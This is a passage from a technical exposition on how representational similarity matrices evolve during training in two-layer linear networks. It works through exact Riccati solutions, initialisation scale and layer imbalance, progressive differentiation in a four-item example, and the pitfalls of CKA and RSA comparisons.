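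Without the bracket, this growth would never stop. The term added to I in the bracket measures the growth accumulated since the start. Because the formula uses the inverse of the bracket, each mode levels off as it approaches its strength s. For small initial weights, this produces the S-shaped learning curves that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived earlier in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

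The example shows how this works in numbers. Keep W1 as before and set W2 = W1^T, which makes the weights balanced and all four blocks equal. Let M be the map with 5 and 2 on the diagonal and 0 off it. The network starts with the correct diagonal, but each input unit also affects the wrong output unit. The Riccati equation gives an initial rate of change of −7/τ for the off-diagonal entry of W1^T W1 and −2/τ for both diagonal entries. The full solution gives these values:

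| Time | First diagonal entry | Second diagonal entry | Off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 τ | 4.94 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 τ | 5.00 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| End | 5 | 2 | 0 |

For the white inputs (√2, 0) and (0, √2), the RSM is twice this matrix. The task requires unrelated outputs for the two items, and their hidden patterns end up at right angles. During training, the diagonal entries dip slightly, although they started at the correct values.

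Braun and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, training always ends with W1^T W1 = V S V^T, W2 W2^T = U S U^T and W2 W1 = M. The initial weights do not appear in these expressions or in the final RSM, which is X^T V S V^T X. If the targets are an exact linear function of the inputs, the output-side matrix is the same.

Evaluating the formula as written causes numerical errors because its exponentials grow without limit. Braun and colleagues rearranged it to contain only decaying exponentials and extended it to networks with different numbers of inputs and outputs. They compared it with simulated training in 50 networks with random architectures and random data, at learning rates between 0.05 and 0.0005. The gap between the calculated and simulated error shrank as the learning rate fell, as expected if finite step size is the only source of disagreement. In further examples with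 small and with large initial weights, the calculated weight correlations also matched the simulations. These comparisons confirm the algebra, but they don't test whether realistic networks satisfy the assumptions.

### How correcting one item changes another

The same blocks determine the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the matrix that describes how a gradient step on one item changes the output for another. Suppose a step with learning rate η corrects only item j, whose output error is e_j. It adds η e_j h_j^T to W2 and η W2^T e_j x_j^T to W1, where h_j is the hidden pattern of item j. If the step is small, the output for item i changes by

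η [(h_i · h_j) e_j + (x_i · x_j) W2 W2^T e_j].

The first term comes from the change in W2, and its size is the RSM entry for the two items. The second comes from the change in W1 and depends on how similar the raw inputs are. For all pairs of items together, Braun and colleagues write

NTK = I ⊗ X^T W1^T W1 X + W2 W2^T ⊗ X^T X,

where ⊗ means replacing every entry of the matrix on its left by that entry times the whole matrix on its right.

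The RSM therefore helps determine how a training step on one input changes the output for another. In the example, the inputs a and b are at right angles, so the second term is zero. At the start of training, the RSM entry for a and b is 2, so a step that corrects a also shifts the output for b by 2η e_a. By the end, the entry is 0, and a further correction to a would not change the output for b to first order. If A and B barely change during training, the NTK also barely changes, which is called lazy learning.

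Zavatone-Veth and colleagues give the corresponding expression for deeper networks, including nonlinear ones. It is a sum over layers, where each term is a representational similarity multiplied by a gradient similarity. The gradient similarity compares how strongly the outputs for the two items depend on the units of the next layer. In the two-layer linear network, the gradient similarities are I and W2 W2^T.

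### White inputs

The exact solution depends on several assumptions. The most restrictive for real data is that the inputs are white, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for instance, are strongly correlated. Let C now stand for the average of x x^T. If C is not the identity, the error term becomes M − P C. The block equations are still closed and can be solved numerically, but they contain terms such as B P C. A quadratic term in a Riccati equation can have a fixed matrix between its two factors but not at its end, so the method of solution fails. Dominé and colleagues accept the whitening assumption in exchange for an exact solution. They also point to a 2024 method that whitens the inputs during training and improved efficiency.

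Two papers give results for special cases. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) analyses correlated inputs for networks with a single output and small initial weights. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives each mode its own input variance δ. From small initial weights, each mode's strength ends at s/δ instead of s, but the rate in its learning curve still depends only on s.

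Absorbing the inputs into the first layer of weights, as *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) does, gives an equivalent loss but generally changes the path that gradient descent follows. This shortcut therefore does not give the RSM of the original network during training.

### Balanced weights

If the weights are not balanced, P^T P does not equal A² and the Riccati equation above is wrong. The final RSM can then also depend on the initial weights. The equations for the weights imply that W2^T W2 and W1 W1^T change at the same rate, so their difference is constant throughout training and balanced weights stay balanced. If the initial weights are very small, the difference starts near zero and stays there while the weights grow, so the network is approximately balanced. This conservation law depends on linearity, and Braun and colleagues found that networks with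 nonlinear units quickly became unbalanced.

Dominé and colleagues relax the condition to W2^T W2 − W1 W1^T = λI, where λ measures how unequal the scales of the two layers are. Then P^T P = A² + λA. The extra term fits into the Riccati equation if F has −λ/2 on the diagonal of its upper left block and λ/2 on the diagonal of its lower right block, and the solution has the same structure as before.

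In exchange, Dominé and colleagues fix the number of hidden units at the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs, whereas Braun and colleagues allow more. Some limit on width is unavoidable, because a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output cannot satisfy the relaxed condition unless λ = 0. Dominé and colleagues argue that standard random weights satisfy it approximately in wide networks, since each entry of the difference approaches the corresponding entry of λI. However, this does not guarantee that the whole matrix is close to λI, because a wide layer has many off-diagonal entries, and their small deviations can add up to a large one.

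### Rank

Braun and colleagues assume that M and the initial W2 W1 both have full rank. If M does not, F may have no inverse, and the formula is then undefined. Dominé and colleagues show that this is not a problem. The term with F^−1 is an integral of e^(2Ft/τ) over time, which exists for any F. For an eigenvalue of zero, the integral grows in proportion to t. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) reports the same linear growth in a related equation for symmetric matrices. The weight correlations in directions that the task doesn't use therefore shrink roughly as 1/t instead of exponentially, and traces of irrelevant input differences can remain in the RSM long after the network has learned the relevant ones.

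Missing directions in the initial weights matter more, because the outer factors have nothing to amplify there. The clearest case is reversal learning, in which a network that has learned a mode must learn it again with the opposite sign. In a balanced network, the initial weights then lie entirely in the shrinking direction, so the exact solution ends at zero and the network never learns the reversed mode. Braun and colleagues found that simulated networks do learn the reversal after a long delay, because numerical noise supplies the missing component. According to Dominé and colleagues, reversal succeeds even in the exact solution if λ is not zero.

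A hidden layer can also have fewer units than there are modes. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that a network with n hidden units, trained from small initial weights, then learns only the n strongest modes.

### Two layers

Adding layers makes the equations harder to solve. *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) presents a theorem by Bah, Rauhut, Terstiege and Westdickenberg that the product P of all the weight matrices still follows its own equation if every pair of neighbouring layers is balanced. But with more than two layers, this equation contains fractional powers of P^T P and P P^T, so it is not a Riccati equation.

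Even without a formula for the whole course of training, balance connects the RSMs of a deep network to its function. With L layers of weights, balance implies that P^T P is the L-th power of W1^T W1, and the RSM of hidden layer k is

X^T (P^T P)^(k/L) X.

Suppose a network with three layers of weights has learned two modes with strengths 8 and 1. Their coefficients in the RSM are 4 and 1 in the first hidden layer, and 16 and 1 in the second, so the stronger mode increasingly dominates the matrix in deeper layers.

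Other recent work extends the solution while keeping the two layers. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) adds a penalty on large weights and still obtains an exactly solvable Riccati equation for white inputs. If the penalty equals the strength of a mode, the network approaches its final state as a power of time instead of exponentially. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) uses the closed-form solution to study very large networks, where following training becomes a problem about random matrices. For networks with nonlinear hidden units, W1^T W1 no longer determines the RSM, so calculating the RSM requires different methods.

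## How the matrix develops when training starts from small weights

When the initial weights are very small, the exact solution for linear networks simplifies to a separate equation for each mode of the task, and the RSM at any moment of training is a weighted sum over the modes. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this case to explain why networks tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, before finer ones, such as bird versus fish.

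### Four items and their modes

Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, the oak and the rose have roots, and each item has one property of its own (it flies, swims, has bark or has petals). The network has one input unit per item and one output unit per property. With this one-hot input, the matrix X of probe items is the identity. Let Y be the table of targets, with a 1 wherever an item has a property and a 0 elsewhere. If we sum the squared error over the items, the matrix M from the exact solution is Y. Averaging the error would only make learning four times slower.

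The matrix Y^T Y counts how many properties two items share. An item shares 3 properties with itself, 2 with the other member of its kingdom and 1 with each member of the other kingdom. The input directions v of the modes are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the strengths s are the square roots of its eigenvalues:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what all items share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.646 |
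| 2: animals versus plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.732 |
| 3: canary versus salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: oak versus rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

In mode 2, for example, the canary's row gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so the strength is √3. The matching output direction u is positive for "moves" and negative for "has roots".

### Why each mode grows along an S-shaped curve

Let c measure how strongly the first layer of weights carries a mode's input direction into the hidden layer, and d how strongly the second layer carries it on to the output direction. If the modes don't interfere with each other, gradient descent gives

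τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd).

Each layer learns at a rate proportional to the other layer's contribution, so when both are tiny, both learn slowly. Small initial weights are approximately balanced, so we can set c = d. The product a = cd, the strength with which the network has learned the mode so far, then follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution from an initial value a0 is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0).

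At first a grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. The time it takes to get from a small value ε to within ε of s is about

(τ/s) ln(s/ε).

Stronger modes therefore finish first. With τ = 1 and all modes starting at 0.001, mode 1 takes 2.98 units of time to finish, mode 2 takes 4.31, and modes 3 and 4 each take 6.91. Mode 1 is half-learned at t = 1.49, mode 2 at t = 2.15, and modes 3 and 4 at t = 3.45.

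The initial weights mostly determine how long it takes before learning becomes noticeable. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, estimate that the steep part of the curve lasts about 2τ/s, whatever the value of a0. Making a0 a thousand times smaller only lengthens the plateau before it, by 3.45τ/s. A network can therefore go through a long plateau and then improve suddenly even though the learning rate and training data never change.

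This requires a hidden layer. If the inputs connect directly to the outputs, the strength of each mode that starts near zero follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where s is its final strength. All modes then approach their final strengths at the same relative rate, without a plateau.

### What happens to the similarities

Up to a rotation of the hidden layer, the first layer of weights is √A(t) V^T, where A(t) is the diagonal matrix of the current strengths. For one-hot inputs,

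RSM = V A(t) V^T.

A mode of strength a adds a v_i v_j to the entry for items i and j. In the example, modes 3 and 4 have the same strength throughout, so a3 stands for both. An item's inner product is (a1 + a2)/4 + a3/2 with itself, (a1 + a2)/4 − a3/2 with the other member of its kingdom, and (a1 − a2)/4 with a member of the other kingdom.

| | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 2.6 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
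| Mode 1 | 0.001 | 2.22 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| Mode 2 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Modes 3 and 4 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Cosine within a kingdom | 0 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Cosine across kingdoms | 0 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Squared distance within a kingdom | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Squared distance across kingdoms | 0.002 | 0.43 | 1.58 | 2.73 |

Measured by cosine similarity, the items first become alike and then separate. Mode 1 grows first and gives every item the same large component, so even a canary and an oak have a cosine of 0.68 at t = 1.8. Mode 2 then separates animals from plants, while the two animals remain nearly identical. Modes 3 and 4 grow last and separate the individual items.

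Measured by distance, the items only move apart. Mode 1 shifts all the patterns by the same amount in the same direction, which changes their cosines but not the distances between them. So whether a study finds that representations "merge" early in training can depend on whether it used cosines or distances. The early similarity across kingdoms also depends on "grows", the property that all the items share. Without it, modes 1 and 2 would have the same strength, and the cosine across kingdoms would stay at zero throughout training.

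At the end of training, the RSM is V S V^T, with entries of 1.59, 0.59 and 0.23. This is the matrix square root of Y^T Y, whose entries are 3, 2 and 1. The hidden layer therefore preserves the organisation of the targets but emphasises the strong distinctions less. The animal–plant mode is three times as strong as the canary–salmon mode in Y^T Y, but only 1.73 times as strong in the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues derive the same square-root relation between hidden similarities and the similarities of the network's outputs. It holds for solutions with the smallest possible weights, which training from small initial weights approximates. Networks with larger weights can produce the same outputs from a different RSM.

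### Progressive differentiation

The theory was a response to earlier simulations. In 2004 the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a nonlinear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. They plotted its hidden patterns with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a plane while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. Animals separated from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items from one another.

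Saxe and colleagues produced a very similar plot directly from the formula for the RSM, using a larger family tree of items. The match shows that progressive differentiation doesn't require nonlinear units. But they judged it by eye, so it doesn't show that the two networks learn at the same speed or have the same similarities.

They also prove that the order does not depend on the particular items chosen. In their model of hierarchical data, each property starts at the root of a family tree with a random value of +1 or −1. Each branch passes the value on, with a small chance of flipping its sign. Items that separated recently therefore share more properties, and the singular value decomposition recovers the branches of the tree and gives larger strengths to the broader distinctions.

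The *Supplementary Information* to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's 2018 paper gives a rule for these strengths when the tree is regular. For any member of a category, s² is the sum of its similarities to all members of that category, including itself, minus the sum of its similarities to the members of a sibling category. For animals, s² is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and for the canary alone it is 3 − 2 = 1.

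Under the same rule, broad distinctions do not always come first. If the similarity across kingdoms were −1 instead of 1, mode 2 would have s² = 7 and mode 1 only 3. The network would then separate animals from plants before it learned what they have in common. In a deeper tree, negative similarities between categories can likewise make an intermediate category, such as birds, stronger than the broader category of animals. Progressive differentiation therefore depends on the broad distinctions in the data also being the strong ones.

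The RSM predicts how the network generalises along the way. Suppose we teach it that canaries have some new property, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit. Saxe and colleagues show that its prediction of this property for item j is then

h_i · h_j / ‖h_i‖²,

where i is the canary. All items in the example have equally long patterns, so this is just their cosine. At t = 1.8, the network would extend the new property to the salmon with a strength of 0.95 and to the oak with 0.68. At the end, these values would be 0.37 and 0.14. Children's generalisations also tend to become narrower as they grow older, which is one of the findings that Saxe and colleagues wanted to explain.

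The same overlap produces temporary mistakes. The output for "salmon flies" should be 0. It starts close to 0, rises to 0.38 at about t = 2.6, and then falls again. Modes 1 and 2 push it up, and mode 3, which corrects it, grows too late to prevent the error. The total error still falls throughout. Without a hidden layer, this mistake would not occur, because all modes would grow together and their contributions would cancel.

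### CKA and RSA on the same run

We know exactly what happens in this network, so it is a useful test of the measures for comparing matrices. Comparing the RSM at each time with the final one gives:

| | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 2.6 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1 |
| RSA correlation | undefined | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between the centred matrices | 2.23 | 1.91 | 1.23 | 0 |

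CKA falls to 0.84 at about t = 2.1 and doesn't return to its initial value until about t = 3.5. By then the network has almost completely learned the difference between animals and plants, yet the CKA curve looks as if the untrained network were almost finished and training then made it worse.

The cause is the spectrum that remains after centring. Mode 1 is the same for every item, so centring removes it entirely. CKA is then the cosine between two lists of three numbers, the current strengths (a2, a3, a3) and the final ones (1.73, 1, 1):

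CKA = (√3 a2 + 2a3) / (√5 · √(a2² + 2a3²)).

At t = 0 the strengths are all equal, so their list points in nearly the same direction as the list of final strengths, (1.73, 1, 1). They are about a thousand times too small, but CKA does not depend on overall scale. At t = 1.8 the list is (0.39, 0.04, 0.04). Every mode is closer to its final strength, but their proportions are further off because mode 2 is so far ahead. The distance between the two centred matrices does depend on scale, and it falls throughout.

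RSA has a different problem. The six pairs of items yield only two distinct similarities, one for the two pairs within a kingdom and one for the four pairs across kingdoms. Because RSA is unaffected by scale and added constants, it depends only on which of the two is larger. Their difference, (a2 − a3)/2, is zero at the start, which makes the correlation undefined, and positive at any later time. RSA is therefore already 1 at t = 0.01, when every mode has grown by less than 6%. It would remain 1 even if the network never learned to distinguish the canary from the salmon.

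(With random initial weights, the similarities within each group would vary a little, and RSA would not jump to 1 at once. But it would approach 1 as soon as mode 2 outgrew this noise, long before modes 3 and 4 mattered.)

Debiased CKA doesn't help here. It ignores the diagonal, so with these four items it also depends only on the difference between the two similarities, and it gives the same values as RSA.

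A larger probe set can reduce the problem if it adds new kinds of relations, not just more pairs with the same two similarities. Eight items in a tree with one more level of branching would have three distinct similarities, so RSA could reflect their relative sizes. In a small task with known modes, it is better to replace the summary measures with v^T K v for each mode, where K is the RSM at a checkpoint. This gives the value of a directly, and the three curves describe every change in the matrix during training.

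### Correlated inputs

Real inputs are not one-hot. A canary may look more like a salmon than like an oak, and the inputs then contain this information before the network learns anything.

If the correlations among the inputs line up with the modes, each mode still grows separately but ends at s/δ, where δ is the input variance along that mode. (The *Supplementary Information* has an extra factor of δ in the growth rate, which doesn't follow from its equations for the separate layers.) The strength s also changes, because it depends on the inputs as well as the targets.

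Similarity between inputs can speed up the learning of one distinction, delay another, and change the final RSM. In the example, suppose the input vectors have length 1, with an inner product of 0.5 within a kingdom and 0 across kingdoms. The network then learns to tell animals from plants sooner, with mode 2 half-learned at t = 1.71 instead of 2.15, but modes 3 and 4 are half-learned later, at t = 5.13 instead of 3.45. The final cosine within a kingdom is 0.58 instead of 0.37, although the targets are the same.

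If the correlations don't line up with the modes, the modes influence each other and the simple formula no longer applies. The qualitative pattern may still hold, since Saxe and colleagues report that Rogers and McClelland also found progressive differentiation and sudden transitions in their simulations with correlated inputs.

### Modes of equal strength

Modes 3 and 4 grow together in the example only because they start at the same value. Suppose random initial weights start the canary–salmon mode at 0.001 and the oak–rose mode at 0.0001. At t = 4, the cosine is 0.49 between the canary and the salmon but still 0.81 between the oak and the rose. The two pairs are equally hard to tell apart, and the difference in cosine disappears by the end of training, but a researcher with only this checkpoint might conclude that the plants are harder.

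This situation is common in artificial tasks, because all the distinctions at one level of a regular tree have the same strength. In that case the singular value decomposition doesn't even determine the individual modes, since any rotation of modes 3 and 4 into each other is equally valid. Repeating the run with several random seeds would show which parts of the order come from the task.

### Random weights and nonlinear units

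The separate equations assume that each mode uses its own direction in the hidden layer from the start. Small random weights don't satisfy this exactly, so the modes compete at first. Saxe and colleagues, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, tested how much this matters using 32 items from a five-level tree, with 1,000 properties. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves with some delay, and so did a network with tanh units, which respond almost linearly to weak input and saturate when input is strong. Saxe and colleagues warn that the good match for nonlinear units probably depends on the task.

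Units that set negative values to zero (ReLU units) can depart from the theory. For a given input, such a unit is either off or behaves linearly, so a group of units that is on for only some of the items learns from a smaller dataset with its own modes. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used this to extend the theory to a task in which an item's properties partly depend on which of three contexts applies. The network behaved like the sum of four linear networks, one that was on in every context and three that were each on in two of the three. The predicted error closely matched the trained ReLU network's, and scaling plots of the hidden patterns from the ReLU network and its gated linear counterpart were nearly identical throughout training.

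This method requires finding the groups first. Jarvis and colleagues note that if a network needs many groups, they will be as hard to interpret as its individual units. Adding a second hidden layer also made the timing less predictable. Across 100 runs, the weights aligned with the modes at different times, so the error curves varied too.

A ReLU network may not follow the linear modes even when the task has a linear solution. Jarvis and colleagues trained one on four points that a plane could separate, with a gap of Δ on each side. The network used the plane when Δ was above about 0.82. For smaller gaps, it learned a nonlinear boundary because this reduced the error faster.

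## How the initial weights decide whether the matrix changes

The step-by-step differentiation described in the previous section depends on small initial weights. If the random initial weights are large, the same network learns the same outputs faster, and its RSM hardly changes.

### Why large random weights keep the matrix fixed

A linear network with one input unit, one output unit and many hidden units is enough to see why. Let w1 be the vector of weights from the input to the hidden units, and w2 the vector of weights from the hidden units to the output. For an input of 1, the RSM is the single number A = w1 · w1 and the output is P = w1 · w2. On the output side, B = w2 · w2. With a target of s, the equations for the four blocks become

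τ dA/dt = τ dB/dt = 2P(s − P) and τ dP/dt = (A + B)(s − P).

If A and B start out equal, they stay equal, and A² − P² stays constant. Once the output has reached the target, the RSM is therefore

A = √(A0² − P0² + s²),

where A0 and P0 are the initial values. For a target of s = 2, three different starts give:

| Initial weights | A0 | P0 | Final A | Time to remove 99% of the initial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
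| Small random | 0.001 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.2 τ |
| Large random | 100 | 0 | 100.02 | 0.02 τ |
| Large balanced | 100 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.27 τ |

P0 is close to zero for random weights because two long random vectors are nearly at right angles. (With N hidden units, P0 is typically about A0/√N.)

In the large random case, each weight vector has length 10 and moves by only 0.1. This is enough because the output is a product, so turning one long vector slightly towards another produces an output of 2. Gradient descent moves w1 in the direction of w2, which is almost at right angles to w1, so the length of w1 barely changes. Small weights have to grow to produce an output of 2, and this growth changes the RSM. In the large balanced case, w1 and w2 are the same vector and the initial output is 50 times too large, so gradient descent shrinks both vectors.

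The same calculation works for several items if the hidden layer is wide enough for all the initial weight vectors to be nearly at right angles. If they all have squared length a, a mode of strength s ends up with strength √(a² + s²) in the RSM. For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the final cosine between two items in the same kingdom is 0.37 when a is tiny, 0.26 when a = 1, and 0.01 when a = 10. Between items in different kingdoms, it is 0.14, 0.11 and 0.005. All three networks produce the same outputs. Learning shifts gradually from rich to lazy as a increases.

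When a is large, W1^T W1 and W2 W2^T barely change, so the NTK barely changes either. Every mode then approaches its target at the same rate, 2a/τ, and the loss falls exponentially, without plateaus.

### Three starts on the same task

Braun and colleagues trained linear networks from all three kinds of initial weights on the same semantic task, which was to link living things to their positions in a family tree.

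| Initial weights | Loss curve | Final weight correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Small random | slow, in steps | match the task |
| Large random | fast, exponential | do not match the task |
| Large balanced | fast, exponential | match the task |

The networks computed the same function at the end of training. When the initial random weights were small, the trained network's similarity matrix W1^T W1 was V S V^T, with fish most similar to each other, less similar to birds and least similar to plants. When the initial weights were large, the matrix kept much of its random initial structure.

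The exact solution implies that the balanced network's RSM ends up with the task's structure, however large the initial weights are. When the weights are balanced, the function the network computes completely determines W1^T W1, so the network can't learn a new function without changing its RSM.

The shape of the loss curve therefore doesn't reveal what kind of representation the network has learned. Independent random draws don't produce large balanced weights, so Braun and colleagues had to construct them. For ordinary random weights, a fast exponential curve is still decent evidence of lazy learning. But the exception can also arise through training, because a linear network that learns a first task from small weights is approximately balanced and remains so when it moves on to a second. It may then learn the second task without a plateau and still reorganise its hidden layer, which can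 only be detected by computing the RSM.

### When one layer starts larger than the other

The overall size of the weights is only part of the explanation. The relative scale of the two layers matters too. It is the λ in the relaxed balance condition of Dominé and colleagues, W2^T W2 − W1 W1^T = λI. A positive λ means that the second layer has larger weights, and a negative λ means that the first layer does. Since λ stays constant during training, it also constrains the final weights. Let a be the final strength of a mode in W1^T W1, and b its final strength in W2 W2^T. The network has learned the mode if ab = s², and the relative scale requires b − a = λ. Solving for a and b gives

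a = √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 and b = √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2.

With four hidden units, the four-item example ends with these input-side strengths and cosines:

| λ | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Modes 3 and 4 | Cosine within a kingdom | Cosine across kingdoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 20.34 | 20.15 | 20.05 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 3.83 | 3 | 2.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
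| 20 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

A negative λ makes the strengths more equal, so that all items end up almost equally unlike each other, whereas a positive λ makes the strengths more unequal. For very large positive λ, a approaches s²/λ, so the RSM becomes proportional to Y^T Y, the table that counts shared properties. Its cosines are 2/3 within a kingdom and 1/3 across kingdoms. The RSMs for λ = 2 and λ = −2 have the same off-diagonal entries (0.50 within a kingdom and 0.21 across kingdoms) and differ only on the diagonal, by exactly 2.

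The pattern is reversed on the output side, because b equals a with the sign of λ flipped. The layer that starts with small weights ends up with the task's structure, while the layer that starts with large weights acts as a nearly fixed projection. Dominé and colleagues also prove that when λ is large, whether positive or negative, learning becomes exponential and every mode approaches its target at the rate |λ|/τ.

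This makes it difficult to test whether learning is lazy. In a network with equal numbers of inputs and outputs and a large positive λ, the NTK barely changes because the large, almost constant W2 W2^T dominates it. The network is lazy by the NTK test, but the cosines between its hidden patterns change a great deal and end up reflecting the task. Dominé and colleagues call this regime "semi-structured lazy". Measuring only NTK movement would miss the structure in the hidden layer, as would measuring only the absolute change in the RSM, since all its entries are small.

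Dominé and colleagues also varied both the overall size and the relative scale of the initial weights, training small networks on random tasks with λ between −9 and 9. In networks with two input, two hidden and two output units, the total movement of the NTK depended only on λ, not on the overall size of the initial weights, and was largest at λ = 0. This agrees with Braun and colleagues' result for large, balanced initial weights.

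Common initialisation methods set λ indirectly, through the widths of the layers. LeCun initialisation, for example, gives each weight a variance of 1 divided by the number of units that feed into its layer. The average λ is then the number of outputs divided by the number of hidden units, minus 1. A classifier with 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs would have an average λ of −0.99. (This is only an average over hidden units, since such a wide hidden layer can't satisfy the condition exactly.)

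### Delayed rich learning in networks that narrow or widen

Large weights in one layer lead to purely lazy learning only if the other layer can solve the task alone. The widths of the layers affect whether it can.

The four-item network has four inputs, four hidden units and seven outputs. If λ is large and negative, the first layer is large and can stay fixed, because its four hidden patterns are all distinct and the second layer can map them to any outputs. If λ is large and positive, the second layer is large instead. It maps four hidden units into a seven-dimensional output space, so its outputs lie in a four-dimensional subspace, which will not contain the targets if the weights are random. Changing the first layer brings the outputs as close to the targets as the fixed second layer allows. To get them closer, the second layer has to change so that this subspace rotates toward the targets.

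Dominé and colleagues call this "delayed rich" learning, because the NTK stays constant at first and changes later. It happens in networks that widen from input to output when λ is large and positive, and in networks that narrow when λ is large and negative. In the narrowing case, it happens because the large first layer passes on only some of the input directions and may omit ones the task needs.

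The delay grows with the size of λ. According to the analysis by Dominé and colleagues, the fast part of learning proceeds at the rate √(s² + λ²/4)/τ. The slow part proceeds at that rate minus |λ|/(2τ), or approximately s²/(|λ|τ). For a mode of strength 1 with λ = 20, the two rates are 10.05/τ and 0.05/τ, a ratio of about 200. A plot of the RSM or the NTK that ends when the loss first levels off could therefore make the network wrongly appear lazy. They simulated the narrowing and widening networks for 4,000 time steps, compared with 100 for the networks of constant width.

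### Transfer and fine-tuning

The relative scale also affects how well a network extends a new property to other items. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a semantic task, then added a new property and taught it to the network for one item only, leaving all the other weights unchanged. Networks with λ = 0 extended the property to other items according to the family tree, while networks with negative λ did not. Networks with positive λ extended it more successfully the larger λ was, even though their learning is lazy by the NTK test.

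The cosines in the table above explain this result because they are also the network's predictions for the untrained items. If the trained item is the canary, the prediction for the salmon is 0.17 at λ = −2 and 0.55 at λ = 2. This is an advantage only if the new property follows the family tree. In the four-item example, the new weights also learn more slowly at λ = 20 than at λ = 0, because their rate of learning is proportional to the squared length of the hidden pattern, which falls from 1.59 to 0.15.

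Dominé and colleagues also changed the relative scale, λ, of pretrained networks before fine-tuning them on new data. Larger values of λ led to faster convergence and better performance, while values near 0 led to worse performance. They tested this only in two-layer linear networks and left practical models to future work.

### Initial weights in nonlinear and recurrent networks

Nonlinear units change some of these predictions. In a ReLU network, the NTK also depends on which inputs activate each unit. Dominé and colleagues cite work by Kunin and colleagues (2024) showing that in these networks, small initial weights in the first layer and large ones in the second lead to fast rich learning instead of lazy learning. Small weight vectors can turn quickly, which changes which inputs activate each unit.

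The effect of the overall size of the initial weights does carry over to nonlinear networks. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares small and large initial weights on XOR (detecting whether exactly one of two conditions holds) with continuous inputs. Networks with small initial weights learned low-dimensional representations that ignored irrelevant inputs, and their W^T W was sparse and low-rank. Networks with large initial weights kept high-dimensional representations determined by those weights. When training left out one region of the inputs, only the networks with small initial weights gave correct outputs there.

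Changing a parameter that controls how far the hidden layer has to move can also make learning lazy, without enlarging the weights. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) does this for a task in which a network judges whether two symbols are the same. In the lazy setting, the hidden weights stayed near their initial values, and the network needed a lot of training data. Rich networks reached the best possible accuracy on new symbols after training on enough different ones.

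In recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into each other, the structure of the initial weights matters as well as their size. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) varies the rank of the initial recurrent weights on standard neuroscience tasks, such as perceptual decisions. Networks with low-rank initial weights changed their representations more than networks with high-rank ones, which agrees with earlier work that measured changes in the weights. But the high-rank networks started with representations that were easier to separate into classes. So the matrix may change little because the initial representation was already useful, not because the network failed to learn a good one.

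*Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives a condition for a similar effect. The task is to accumulate an input over time, which requires the recurrent weights to have an eigenvalue of 1 − c, where c depends on the task. The eigenvalues of random initial weights fill a disc of radius σ. If 1 − c is smaller than σ, the random dynamics already provide the memory the task needs, and the network can learn it with almost no change in its recurrent weights. If 1 − c is larger than σ, the recurrent weights must change. Whether learning is lazy therefore depends on both the task and the initial weights.

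Even when the initial weights are small, noise as well as the task can shape the result. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026), the weights grow from small values to a matrix of approximately rank one, which aligns with the direction in which the noise is weakest. Weights along noisier directions grow more slowly.

### Networks that change late in training

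A network can also start lazily and reorganise its hidden layer long after it has fitted the training data. One possible cause is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If we add γ/2 times the sum of all squared weights to the one-input network's loss (half the squared error), A² − P² decays as e^(−4γt/τ) instead of staying constant. With large random weights and γ = 0.001, the output reaches its target after about 0.02 τ, when A is still 100, but A takes about 2,000 τ to fall to 2.8. The training loss is almost flat for nearly all of this time.

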